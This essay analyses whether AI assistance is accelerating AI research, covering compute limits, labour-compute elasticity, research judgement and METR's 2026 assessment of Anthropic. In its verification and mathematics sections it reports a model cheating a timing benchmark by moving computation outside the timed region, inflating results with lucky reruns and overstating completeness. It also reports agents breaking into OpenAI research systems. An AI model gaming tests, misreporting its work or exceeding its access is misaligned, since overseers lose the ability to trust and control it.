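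Researchers can run several experiments at once while chips are free, so a long wait for one result does not always mean fewer results. Once the cluster is full, the number of chips limits how many experiments the company can run, however quickly people and agents write them. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Spare chips don't help much with this research, because the time each experiment takes limits its progress.

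### How the computing budget divides

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training" and $1 billion on "research", with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, Epoch AI combined them, for a total of about $5 billion. It separately estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released had cost about $500 million.

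That second number is rough. For GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the estimate, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. Even the high figure, which is unlikely, is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 12.3 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Both companies spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, so the low share for final runs isn't limited to the largest laboratories.

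Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating artificial training data and training models that the company never releases. It is also measured in money rather than calculations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because of gaps between runs, failed jobs and debugging. Better software and more attentive agents could partly recover this idle capacity.

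Even AI 2027, in which AI labour drives nearly all the late acceleration, assumes that experiments use a lot of computing power. Its *Compute Forecast* allocates about 35 percent of the leading company's computing power to experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to running the AI researchers themselves.

### Labour and compute in one formula

The simplest way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb–Douglas formula, which gives each a fixed weight:

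*R* = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1−*a*)

Here *R* is the pace of research, *L* is labour and *E* is experiment compute, all measured relative to a starting value of 1. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. The two exponents add to 1 because doubling both the researchers' speed and the compute for experiments should about double a company's pace of research.

If *a* is 0.55, ten times the labour with the same compute multiplies the pace by 10 to the power 0.55, or about 3.5. Another tenfold increase in labour does the same. Each additional unit of labour adds less than the one before, but more labour always increases the pace.

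That may be too optimistic. A thousand brilliant researchers who share one graphics processor would soon run out of useful things to do. The more general formula therefore lets the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, vary:

*R* = [*a* *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*a*) *E*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

This elasticity measures how easily labour replaces compute, whereas the one in Kwa's calculation concerned coding and a researcher's other work. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to Cobb–Douglas. At 0, the scarcer input sets the pace and more of the other is useless. With *a* at 0.55 and compute held constant, the results are:

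| Elasticity *σ* | Pace with 2.8 times the labour | With 10 times | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 12.6 | none |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 41 | none |

Extra labour can speed up research only up to a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, but without limit if it is above 1. This difference is decisive for a takeover scenario that relies on AI labour and a nearly fixed stock of chips, but it hardly shows at the level of uplift that AI companies may have reached in 2026. With 2.8 times the labour, research runs at 1.6 times its original pace if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.9 times if it is 2.58, a gap well within the error of any current measurement. A company's research could therefore be much faster today and still be close to its ceiling.

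The interviewees seem to have had a ceiling, or something like it, in mind. With 900 times the labour, the fixed-weight formula gives a pace of 42, twice their highest guess. An elasticity of 0.5 gives about 2, and 0.9 gives about 22, so their guesses correspond to elasticities between roughly 0.5 and 0.9. The comparison is loose, because 30 copies of a researcher would get less done than one researcher who thinks 30 times faster.

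### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

With a weight of 0.55, the formula converts Kwa's estimate of 2.8 for researcher uplift at Anthropic, based on the growth in merged code, into a research speed-up of about 1.8. Doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of 2 to the power 1/0.55, or about 3.5. The weight comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) presents it as his judgement, and he trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

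Greenblatt also considers weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. An uplift of 2.8 makes research only 1.4 times as fast at a weight of 0.3, but twice as fast at 0.7. At 0.3, doubling the pace takes a tenfold uplift. The uncertainty about the weight matters as much as all the doubts about wordy code.

AI progress also speeds up less than research does. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, which AI assistance does not directly enlarge. On that split, a research speed-up of 1.8 makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. His best guess for uplift in April 2026 was about 1.55, well below Kwa's figure, and it gives a research speed-up of 1.3.

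Anthropic seems to have assumed a much tighter limit. When it released Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Its staff poll had put that uplift at fourfold, so the required uplift would be about fortyfold. With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs, a fortyfold uplift would no more than double progress if labour had a weight of about 0.25, which is below his lowest value. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's claim very unlikely if the poll measured what he means by uplift. Anthropic may have meant something vaguer, and it did not publish its calculation.

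By this formula, the 25-fold research speed-up in AI 2027 takes about 350 times the labour, and the 250-fold speed-up takes about 23,000 times, which is far beyond the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula. The scenario can reach these speed-ups with less labour if AI researchers also learn much more from each experiment than people do.

All these calculations hold compute constant to isolate the effect of AI assistance, but compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Kwa calculates that tripling experiment compute every year raises the research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year, even without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, the research input would be about five times as large, but AI assistance would account for only a factor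 of two. A company's research can therefore speed up greatly even when the feedback loop contributes less than the growth in compute.

### Estimating the elasticity from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity between labour and compute from AI companies' choices. This elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If it can easily replace their labour, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee; otherwise, the ratio should have changed little.

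Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts include sales and office staff. Some of the wages come from financial statements, and others from job advertisements and salary websites. For compute, they used chip rental prices and Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind each company's models.

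They analysed these data in two ways. Counting compute in raw calculations, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. Then they counted it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity came out at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that they hardly replace each other at all. (A value below zero is impossible in the model.)

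The same purchases can support both results. Suppose compute falls to a tenth of its old price relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. Measured in compute, the elasticity is 2, a strong response to the lower price. But suppose the company's largest model has also grown 100-fold, so that a full-size experiment takes 100 times as much compute. Each researcher can then run only as many of these experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. Measured in full-size experiments, the elasticity is 0, because the company has not replaced any experiments with labour despite their higher price.

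The data are not enough to determine which way of counting is right, partly because they include no yearly figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu instead set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on the same press reports that Epoch AI used. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Epoch AI's estimate, however, implies that research used far more compute than final training runs did. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but the estimate of zero could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

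The higher estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, with a different calculation of compute prices. The lower estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but all the checks rely on the assumption about research compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In July 2026, METR listed experiments among several possible bottlenecks and did not consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

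### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The disagreement is therefore about whether a company with bigger models needs bigger experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a fixed stock of chips can run many experiments, and faster researchers can make good use of it. If they have to test ideas near full size, each experiment needs more computing power with every new generation of models.

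Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the algorithmic gains of 2012 to 2023 by removing improvements from small language models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements tested made the small models only 7.9 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field as a whole.

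Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The biggest change of the period was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word after another, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times the compute of a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gap to the compute budgets of 2023 and got a factor of 352.

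Gundlach and colleagues found a second gain of this kind in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. An influential rule from 2020 allotted too little compute to data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models used to derive it, and a better rule followed in 2022. The correction made little difference to small models but gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. Multiplied together, the two changes give a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct. That is 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, the natural way to divide up gains that multiply.

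The paper extrapolates its trend lines to about a million times the compute at which they begin. Its largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It also leaves out most improvements in data, and everything after 2023. The exact multipliers could be far off if the LSTM trend bends.

Taken at face value, the result supports pessimism about small experiments. A laboratory that had tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen a respectable improvement but missed that it was the most important one of the decade. Some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better. One of Forethought's interviewees gave training a model on human ratings of its answers as a likely example. This works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

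But Gundlach and colleagues also showed that small experiments can reveal how an idea will scale. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by training models of several sizes, all small enough for ordinary hardware, and comparing the slopes. A laboratory that did this routinely could spot some of the ideas that improve with scale using little computing power. It would still need larger runs to confirm them, and it would have to try many more ideas because, unlike these researchers, it wouldn't already know which one won. Most of the smaller changes helped about equally at every size they tested, so small models work well for trying them.

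*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight modern chips. Among those that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Experiments therefore had to use more compute over time, but their requirements grew more slowly than those of the models.

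If that is right, both of Whitfill and Wu's versions are too extreme, because one assumes that experiments need not grow at all and the other assumes that they must grow as fast as the largest models. But Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, and the half that needed little compute could include most of the minor ones.

### Getting more from the same chips

Compute limits research less if AI labour can make each chip-hour more informative, for example by running smaller tests or stopping bad experiments early. Suppose three quarters of a team's runs fail, and an agent that monitors them constantly can recognise each failure after a tenth of the run. The same set of experiments then takes 32.5 percent of the compute it took before, so the team can run about three times as many with its original compute. However, some methods start slowly and win in the end, and an agent that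 judges runs too early would stop those as well.

Agents can also make the code itself more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did, or catch bugs before a run wastes a week of computing. Forethought's interviewees expected this to help most in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward and the code is unusually prone to bugs. They expected it to help less in the largest experiments, because teams usually remove the bugs in small trial runs first. They disagreed about how much computing could be saved. One thought companies already used their chips about as well as they could, especially for large jobs. Another counted experiments based on confused questions as bugs and thought avoiding them would save a great deal. Choosing experiments better could save more than any of these methods, but it depends on research judgement.

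Some AI research needs few chips. Writing better instructions for a model, or building software that lets it use tools, can make it more useful without a large training run. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular job, was limited more by talent than by compute. AI labour could speed up this kind of research a lot, although a company may exhaust the easy gains and then need a better underlying model.

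Under the fixed-weight formula, if AI labour gets 50 percent more information from every chip, that counts as 1.5 times the compute and multiplies the pace of research by 1.5 to the power 0.45, a 20 percent increase. Combined with an uplift of 2.8, this would raise the research speed-up from 1.8 to 2.1. Doubling the pace through such savings alone would take 4.7 times as much information per chip. This calculation risks counting the same gain twice, because careful design of experiments is one of the main ways labour replaces compute, so Greenblatt's weight for labour already includes some of it.

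In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland defend large speed-ups with a thought experiment about an AI company that has the same total compute as a real one but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with far more and faster researchers to make much more.

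The argument is appealing but does not rule out a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights as before, a company with a tenth of the labour works at a sixth of the pace, while a company with ten times the labour works at only twice the pace. Losing researchers can therefore slow a company greatly even where adding them would speed it up little. It need not be a coincidence that today's companies sit just where the gains from more researchers run out, because they choose how much to spend on each input, and a company with too many researchers for its chips would buy more chips.

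### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

If experiments are waiting for chips, any chips that one project gives up should soon be used by another. New safety rules at OpenAI created an unplanned test of this. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted work on them to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline.

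These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers evidently had other work ready, or found some within days. This fits a backlog of experiments better than a shortage of people or agents at OpenAI to think of them, since such a shortage should have left more of the chips idle.

Three weeks earlier, on 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training jobs depended on, after discovering that agents had broken into its research systems. It later restored the service with strict new limits, and computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Chips were available then, but people had to do a lot of engineering before they could use them, so the scarce input can evidently change within a month.

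The August figures cover only reinforcement learning, during one week at one company. Most of the Astra work between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements, so the restrictions did not displace only research on making models more capable. A company that has already paid for its chips also has a reason to keep them busy, even with experiments it would not otherwise have run. OpenAI measured how many chips the replacement work occupied, but not how much anyone learned from it.

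## Choosing research questions and judging results

Keeping the chips busy helps only if the experiments are worth running and someone interprets the results correctly. This takes research judgement, which researchers often call research taste. A researcher must choose problems whose solutions would matter and that look solvable with the means at hand, design tests that can distinguish between explanations, and make sense of ambiguous results. They must also know when to abandon an idea, which is hard because good ideas often fail at first too.

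In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks this skill comes largely from experience, which acts like training data for a model. Part of the skill is intuition about which oddities deserve attention, and part is explicit knowledge that lets a researcher explain the intuition. People gain experience slowly because months may pass before anybody knows whether a project was a good choice. The same delay makes it hard to train a model in judgement. A company can generate large numbers of coding exercises that a computer grades, but it can't rerun a year of research to see whether another project would have produced better results.

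Judgement takes up a larger share of research time as the other work gets faster. Suppose a project takes ten days, nine for building and running the experiment and one for deciding what to test and what the result means. If AI makes the building and running ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days, and judgement takes more than half of that. But a bad choice now wastes about two days instead of ten, so the team has time for more of them. Much of the disagreement about whether judgement limits AI research is about which effect is larger.

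### What researchers expected

In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about automating their work. They mostly expected coding and debugging to account for the early gains.

The five people Forethought interviewed in March 2024 disagreed about how much it would help to make better choices about research. One said many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so someone better at choosing would find more of them. A third expected substantial speed-ups once AI matched people at setting priorities and planning research.

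The second view implies large gains from choosing experiments better. Suppose one experiment in 20 is a hit, and hits provide half of what a company learns. Choosing well enough to get two hits in every 20 would increase the total learned by nearly half without more chips. If all experiments were worth about the same, better choices would gain almost nothing.

At the July 2025 workshop in Georgetown, Toner and colleagues heard two accounts in which people stay central to AI research. In one, AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot come up with new research programmes, so progress still depends on how fast people come up with them. In the other, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people move on to that work. Other participants expected AI to overcome each obstacle in turn. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas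 or setting research strategy, and warned that there may be little evidence of progress on such tasks until shortly before AI can do all of the research.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the largest of the interview studies, with 25 people interviewed in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 expected AI to progress gradually from helping with programming to doing research independently. One scientist at a leading company thought that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". On this view, judgement would hardly be a separate obstacle. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

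The three interview studies cover 38 people at most. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of whom they found through publications on the subject or professional connections, and most did not take part. All the interviews took place before agents could work for hours without help, so they are better evidence of where researchers disagreed than of what AI can do now.

### AI ideas before and after the experiment

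In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University tested one part of judgement, coming up with a promising idea. They asked 49 specialists in language processing to write a research proposal each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. They used a language model to give all the proposals a similar style. Other specialists then rated them without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, the AI proposals averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human ones 4.8. The human writers worked to a deadline and, on average, considered their ideas only slightly better than their typical ones.

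Their next study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested how well the ideas worked in practice. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 specialists a human or AI idea. The specialists spent about 100 hours each, on average, carrying out the idea and then wrote a short paper, which reviewers again rated blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

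The reviewers in the first study had therefore overrated the AI ideas. A company that asks a model for proposals and picks the most exciting ones could make the same mistake, and would find out only after paying for the experiments. The follow-up is small, though, and both studies tested a model from 2024.

### What the AI companies observed in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained when it had to choose the goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of work in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, where people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

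High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that agents produce at OpenAI, but this is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. A decision to drop a project takes one line, while the code for an experiment takes thousands, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports safety tests, includes a survey of 18 staff members. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and another four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. The weaknesses staff reported included taste, checking its own work, understanding the organisation's priorities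 and managing a vague task for a week.

During the first weeks of internal use, some staff believed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

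Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. From its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, it picked 129 moments when the person had taken a detour while investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the person had the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

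Anthropic had selected moments at which the person's choice left room for improvement, so this result does not mean that the models had overtaken people. On another 127 moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. At these rates, a model would win half of all decisions only if about two thirds of the human choices were weak. A company could limit its use of the model's advice to the weak moments, but recognising those moments also takes judgement.

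The improvement between the two models is more informative than either score, since both were tested on the same 129 moments. If the improvement continues, a lack of judgement may not hold the models back for long. Ted Moskovitz of Anthropic similarly said in an interview for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that Mythos seemed to have better research taste than any earlier model but was still "not as good as your average researcher", perhaps meaning the average at Anthropic.

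Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, still described the model as far from substituting for the company's research staff.

### Checking what agents produce

People also have to check whether an agent's results are true. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. At the end of the job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. The program typically took 7.58 microseconds, and the "best" run took 7.473, about two standard deviations less. Chance alone should produce three or four runs that lucky in 160. In another session, the model reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

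Such errors were less serious by September 2026, but they still occurred. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts even when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and failed to verify important claims. These habits are harmful in research because a false result can send a team in the wrong direction for weeks.

At OpenAI's August 2026 rate of about 25 hours of agent work per eight-hour workday, a person who needed 15 minutes to check each hour of that work would spend more than six hours a day checking. If the number of agents doubled, the person could not keep up without checking less of their work or checking it faster.

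Automatic checks can take over part of this work. Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and a retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures on its claude.ai website, all of which human engineers had missed. Passing a test is also a lower standard than doing good work. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

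Human review limits the speed of research only as long as companies require it. Participants at the Georgetown workshop expected competition to push companies to automate as fast as they could, which would leave less time for review. A professor in Field and colleagues' study predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." A company that did so would move faster at first but be less likely to notice when its agents were wrong or pursuing goals nobody had given them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions. These figures would help outsiders tell whether a company has found faster ways to check its agents' work or has stopped checking it.

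### Many attempts instead of good choices

Anthropic argues that AI research needs judgement less often than those who see it as the decisive obstacle think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at that. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each person can direct far more work than before.

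One of its experiments, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, shows what persistence can achieve. Researchers measured how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong one did when they trained it on correct answers. The task was to close the gap between the two using only the weak model's supervision. Two people recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

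However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Because the agents had a score to aim at, they could make up for poor choices by trying more approaches. But they could not tell from the score that their solution worked only in the small setting.

The value of extra attempts depends on how reliable the test is. Suppose a team picks 100 ideas of which ten truly work, while an AI system with worse taste produces 1,000 ideas of which ten work. A quick experiment detects 80 percent of the working ideas but also wrongly passes 5 percent of the rest:

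| | 100 ideas chosen by people | 1,000 ideas from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that work | 10 | 10 |
| Working ideas that pass | 8 | 8 |
| Useless ideas that pass | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of passing ideas that work | 64% | 14% |

The AI system finds as many good ideas as the people do, but mixes them with about 50 useless ones. A second test with the same error rates would fix most of this, because about 72 percent of the ideas that passed both would work. The team would have to run 57 or 58 repeat tests instead of 12 or 13. A second test helps only if the errors are random. If an idea helps small models and harms large ones, it will pass every small test, and the team will discover the harm only in a large run.

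Extra attempts also need to differ from earlier ones to be useful. When Si and colleagues had their system write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. Newer models may repeat themselves less, but a company that counts ideas without checking for duplicates could easily overestimate how many different ideas its agents are exploring.

Past efficiency gains also give some reason to doubt Anthropic's argument. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. If a few big ideas matter that much, making many small improvements quickly is no substitute for finding them. But researchers found the better rule by measuring more carefully, and agents might well be able to make discoveries like that.

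### How far AI research resembles mathematics

Mathematical results from 2026 rule out the strongest claim about judgement, that AI cannot produce original ideas. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

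According to Mowshowitz, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about one in eleven. A success rate that low does little harm in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The Xena Project, which promotes such checking, found that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code. In the example above, a perfect checker would reject all 49.5 of the useless ideas that pass. The only drawback of more attempts would then be the computing power they use.

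METR (2026) expects improvements to be easy to verify in some parts of AI research: running finished models, the later stages of training, and getting better work out of an existing model. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

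Even here the comparison has limits. A good proof checker is very hard to fool, but a timing test is easier to cheat because it measures only the part of the program that someone chose to time. While taking that test, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part, so the code looked faster than it was. Anthropic excluded the attempts in which it caught this kind of cheating.

Other AI research is much less like mathematics. METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it learns whether a new method works in its largest models. Unlike a proved theorem, a training method that works this year may fail in a model ten times larger. Many goals have no agreed score, such as making a model more helpful in a long conversation or less likely to deceive its users. An agent that aims at a substitute score may improve it without reaching the goal.

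Mathematics also provides little evidence about choosing problems. Famous conjectures come with decades of human opinion about their importance, and OpenAI's model had a list of problems to work on. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. At an AI company, someone still has to decide whether to spend the next month of computing on a new kind of network, better training data or a safer way of supervising agents. The company can rarely try all three at full scale and compare the results.

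## Whether AI capabilities have improved faster

If AI assistance speeds up research, AI models should eventually improve faster. Improvement has sped up twice, across the leading models from 2024 and at Anthropic from late 2025. The first acceleration came before AI could do much research, so it must have had another cause, which may also explain part of the second.

### The faster trend from 2024

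METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, models succeeded nearly every time at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than a tenth of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours.

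METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the recent trend came out much steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, puts current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

This pace is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler repeated METR’s analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error of plausible size could put any horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

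Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't necessarily reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human working time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so their horizons grew faster than their abilities did. Correcting for this would, if anything, make the later acceleration look larger.

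Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index doesn't depend on how long humans take to complete tasks. Epoch AI looked for acceleration since 2023 in four measures and found strong evidence in three of them (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well on any single measure, so the exact rate is uncertain.

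Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies first train them to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to train them to reason this way. The gain from the second stage can be very large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

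A new training stage can produce a burst of progress because it uses little compute at first. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of the compute in a training run, a company can increase it tenfold and add only 9 percent to the total. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase makes the whole run use 5.5 times as much compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

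AI assistance is a poor explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Research staff mostly had code completion and chat that year, and the amount of code merged per person at Anthropic had not yet begun to rise. Capabilities can therefore accelerate sharply without much of a feedback loop, as they did from 2023 to 2025, so a faster trend is weak evidence that such a loop exists.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

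The best evidence on whether AI capabilities have improved faster comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

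Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, because it covers only performance on well-specified tasks.

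The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is too narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. When METR also changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is possible because ability has no natural unit. If three models score 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady only because someone has decided that the two gaps are equal. Anyone who thinks the second gap was harder to cross would stretch the upper end of the scale, and the same test results would show an acceleration.

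The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

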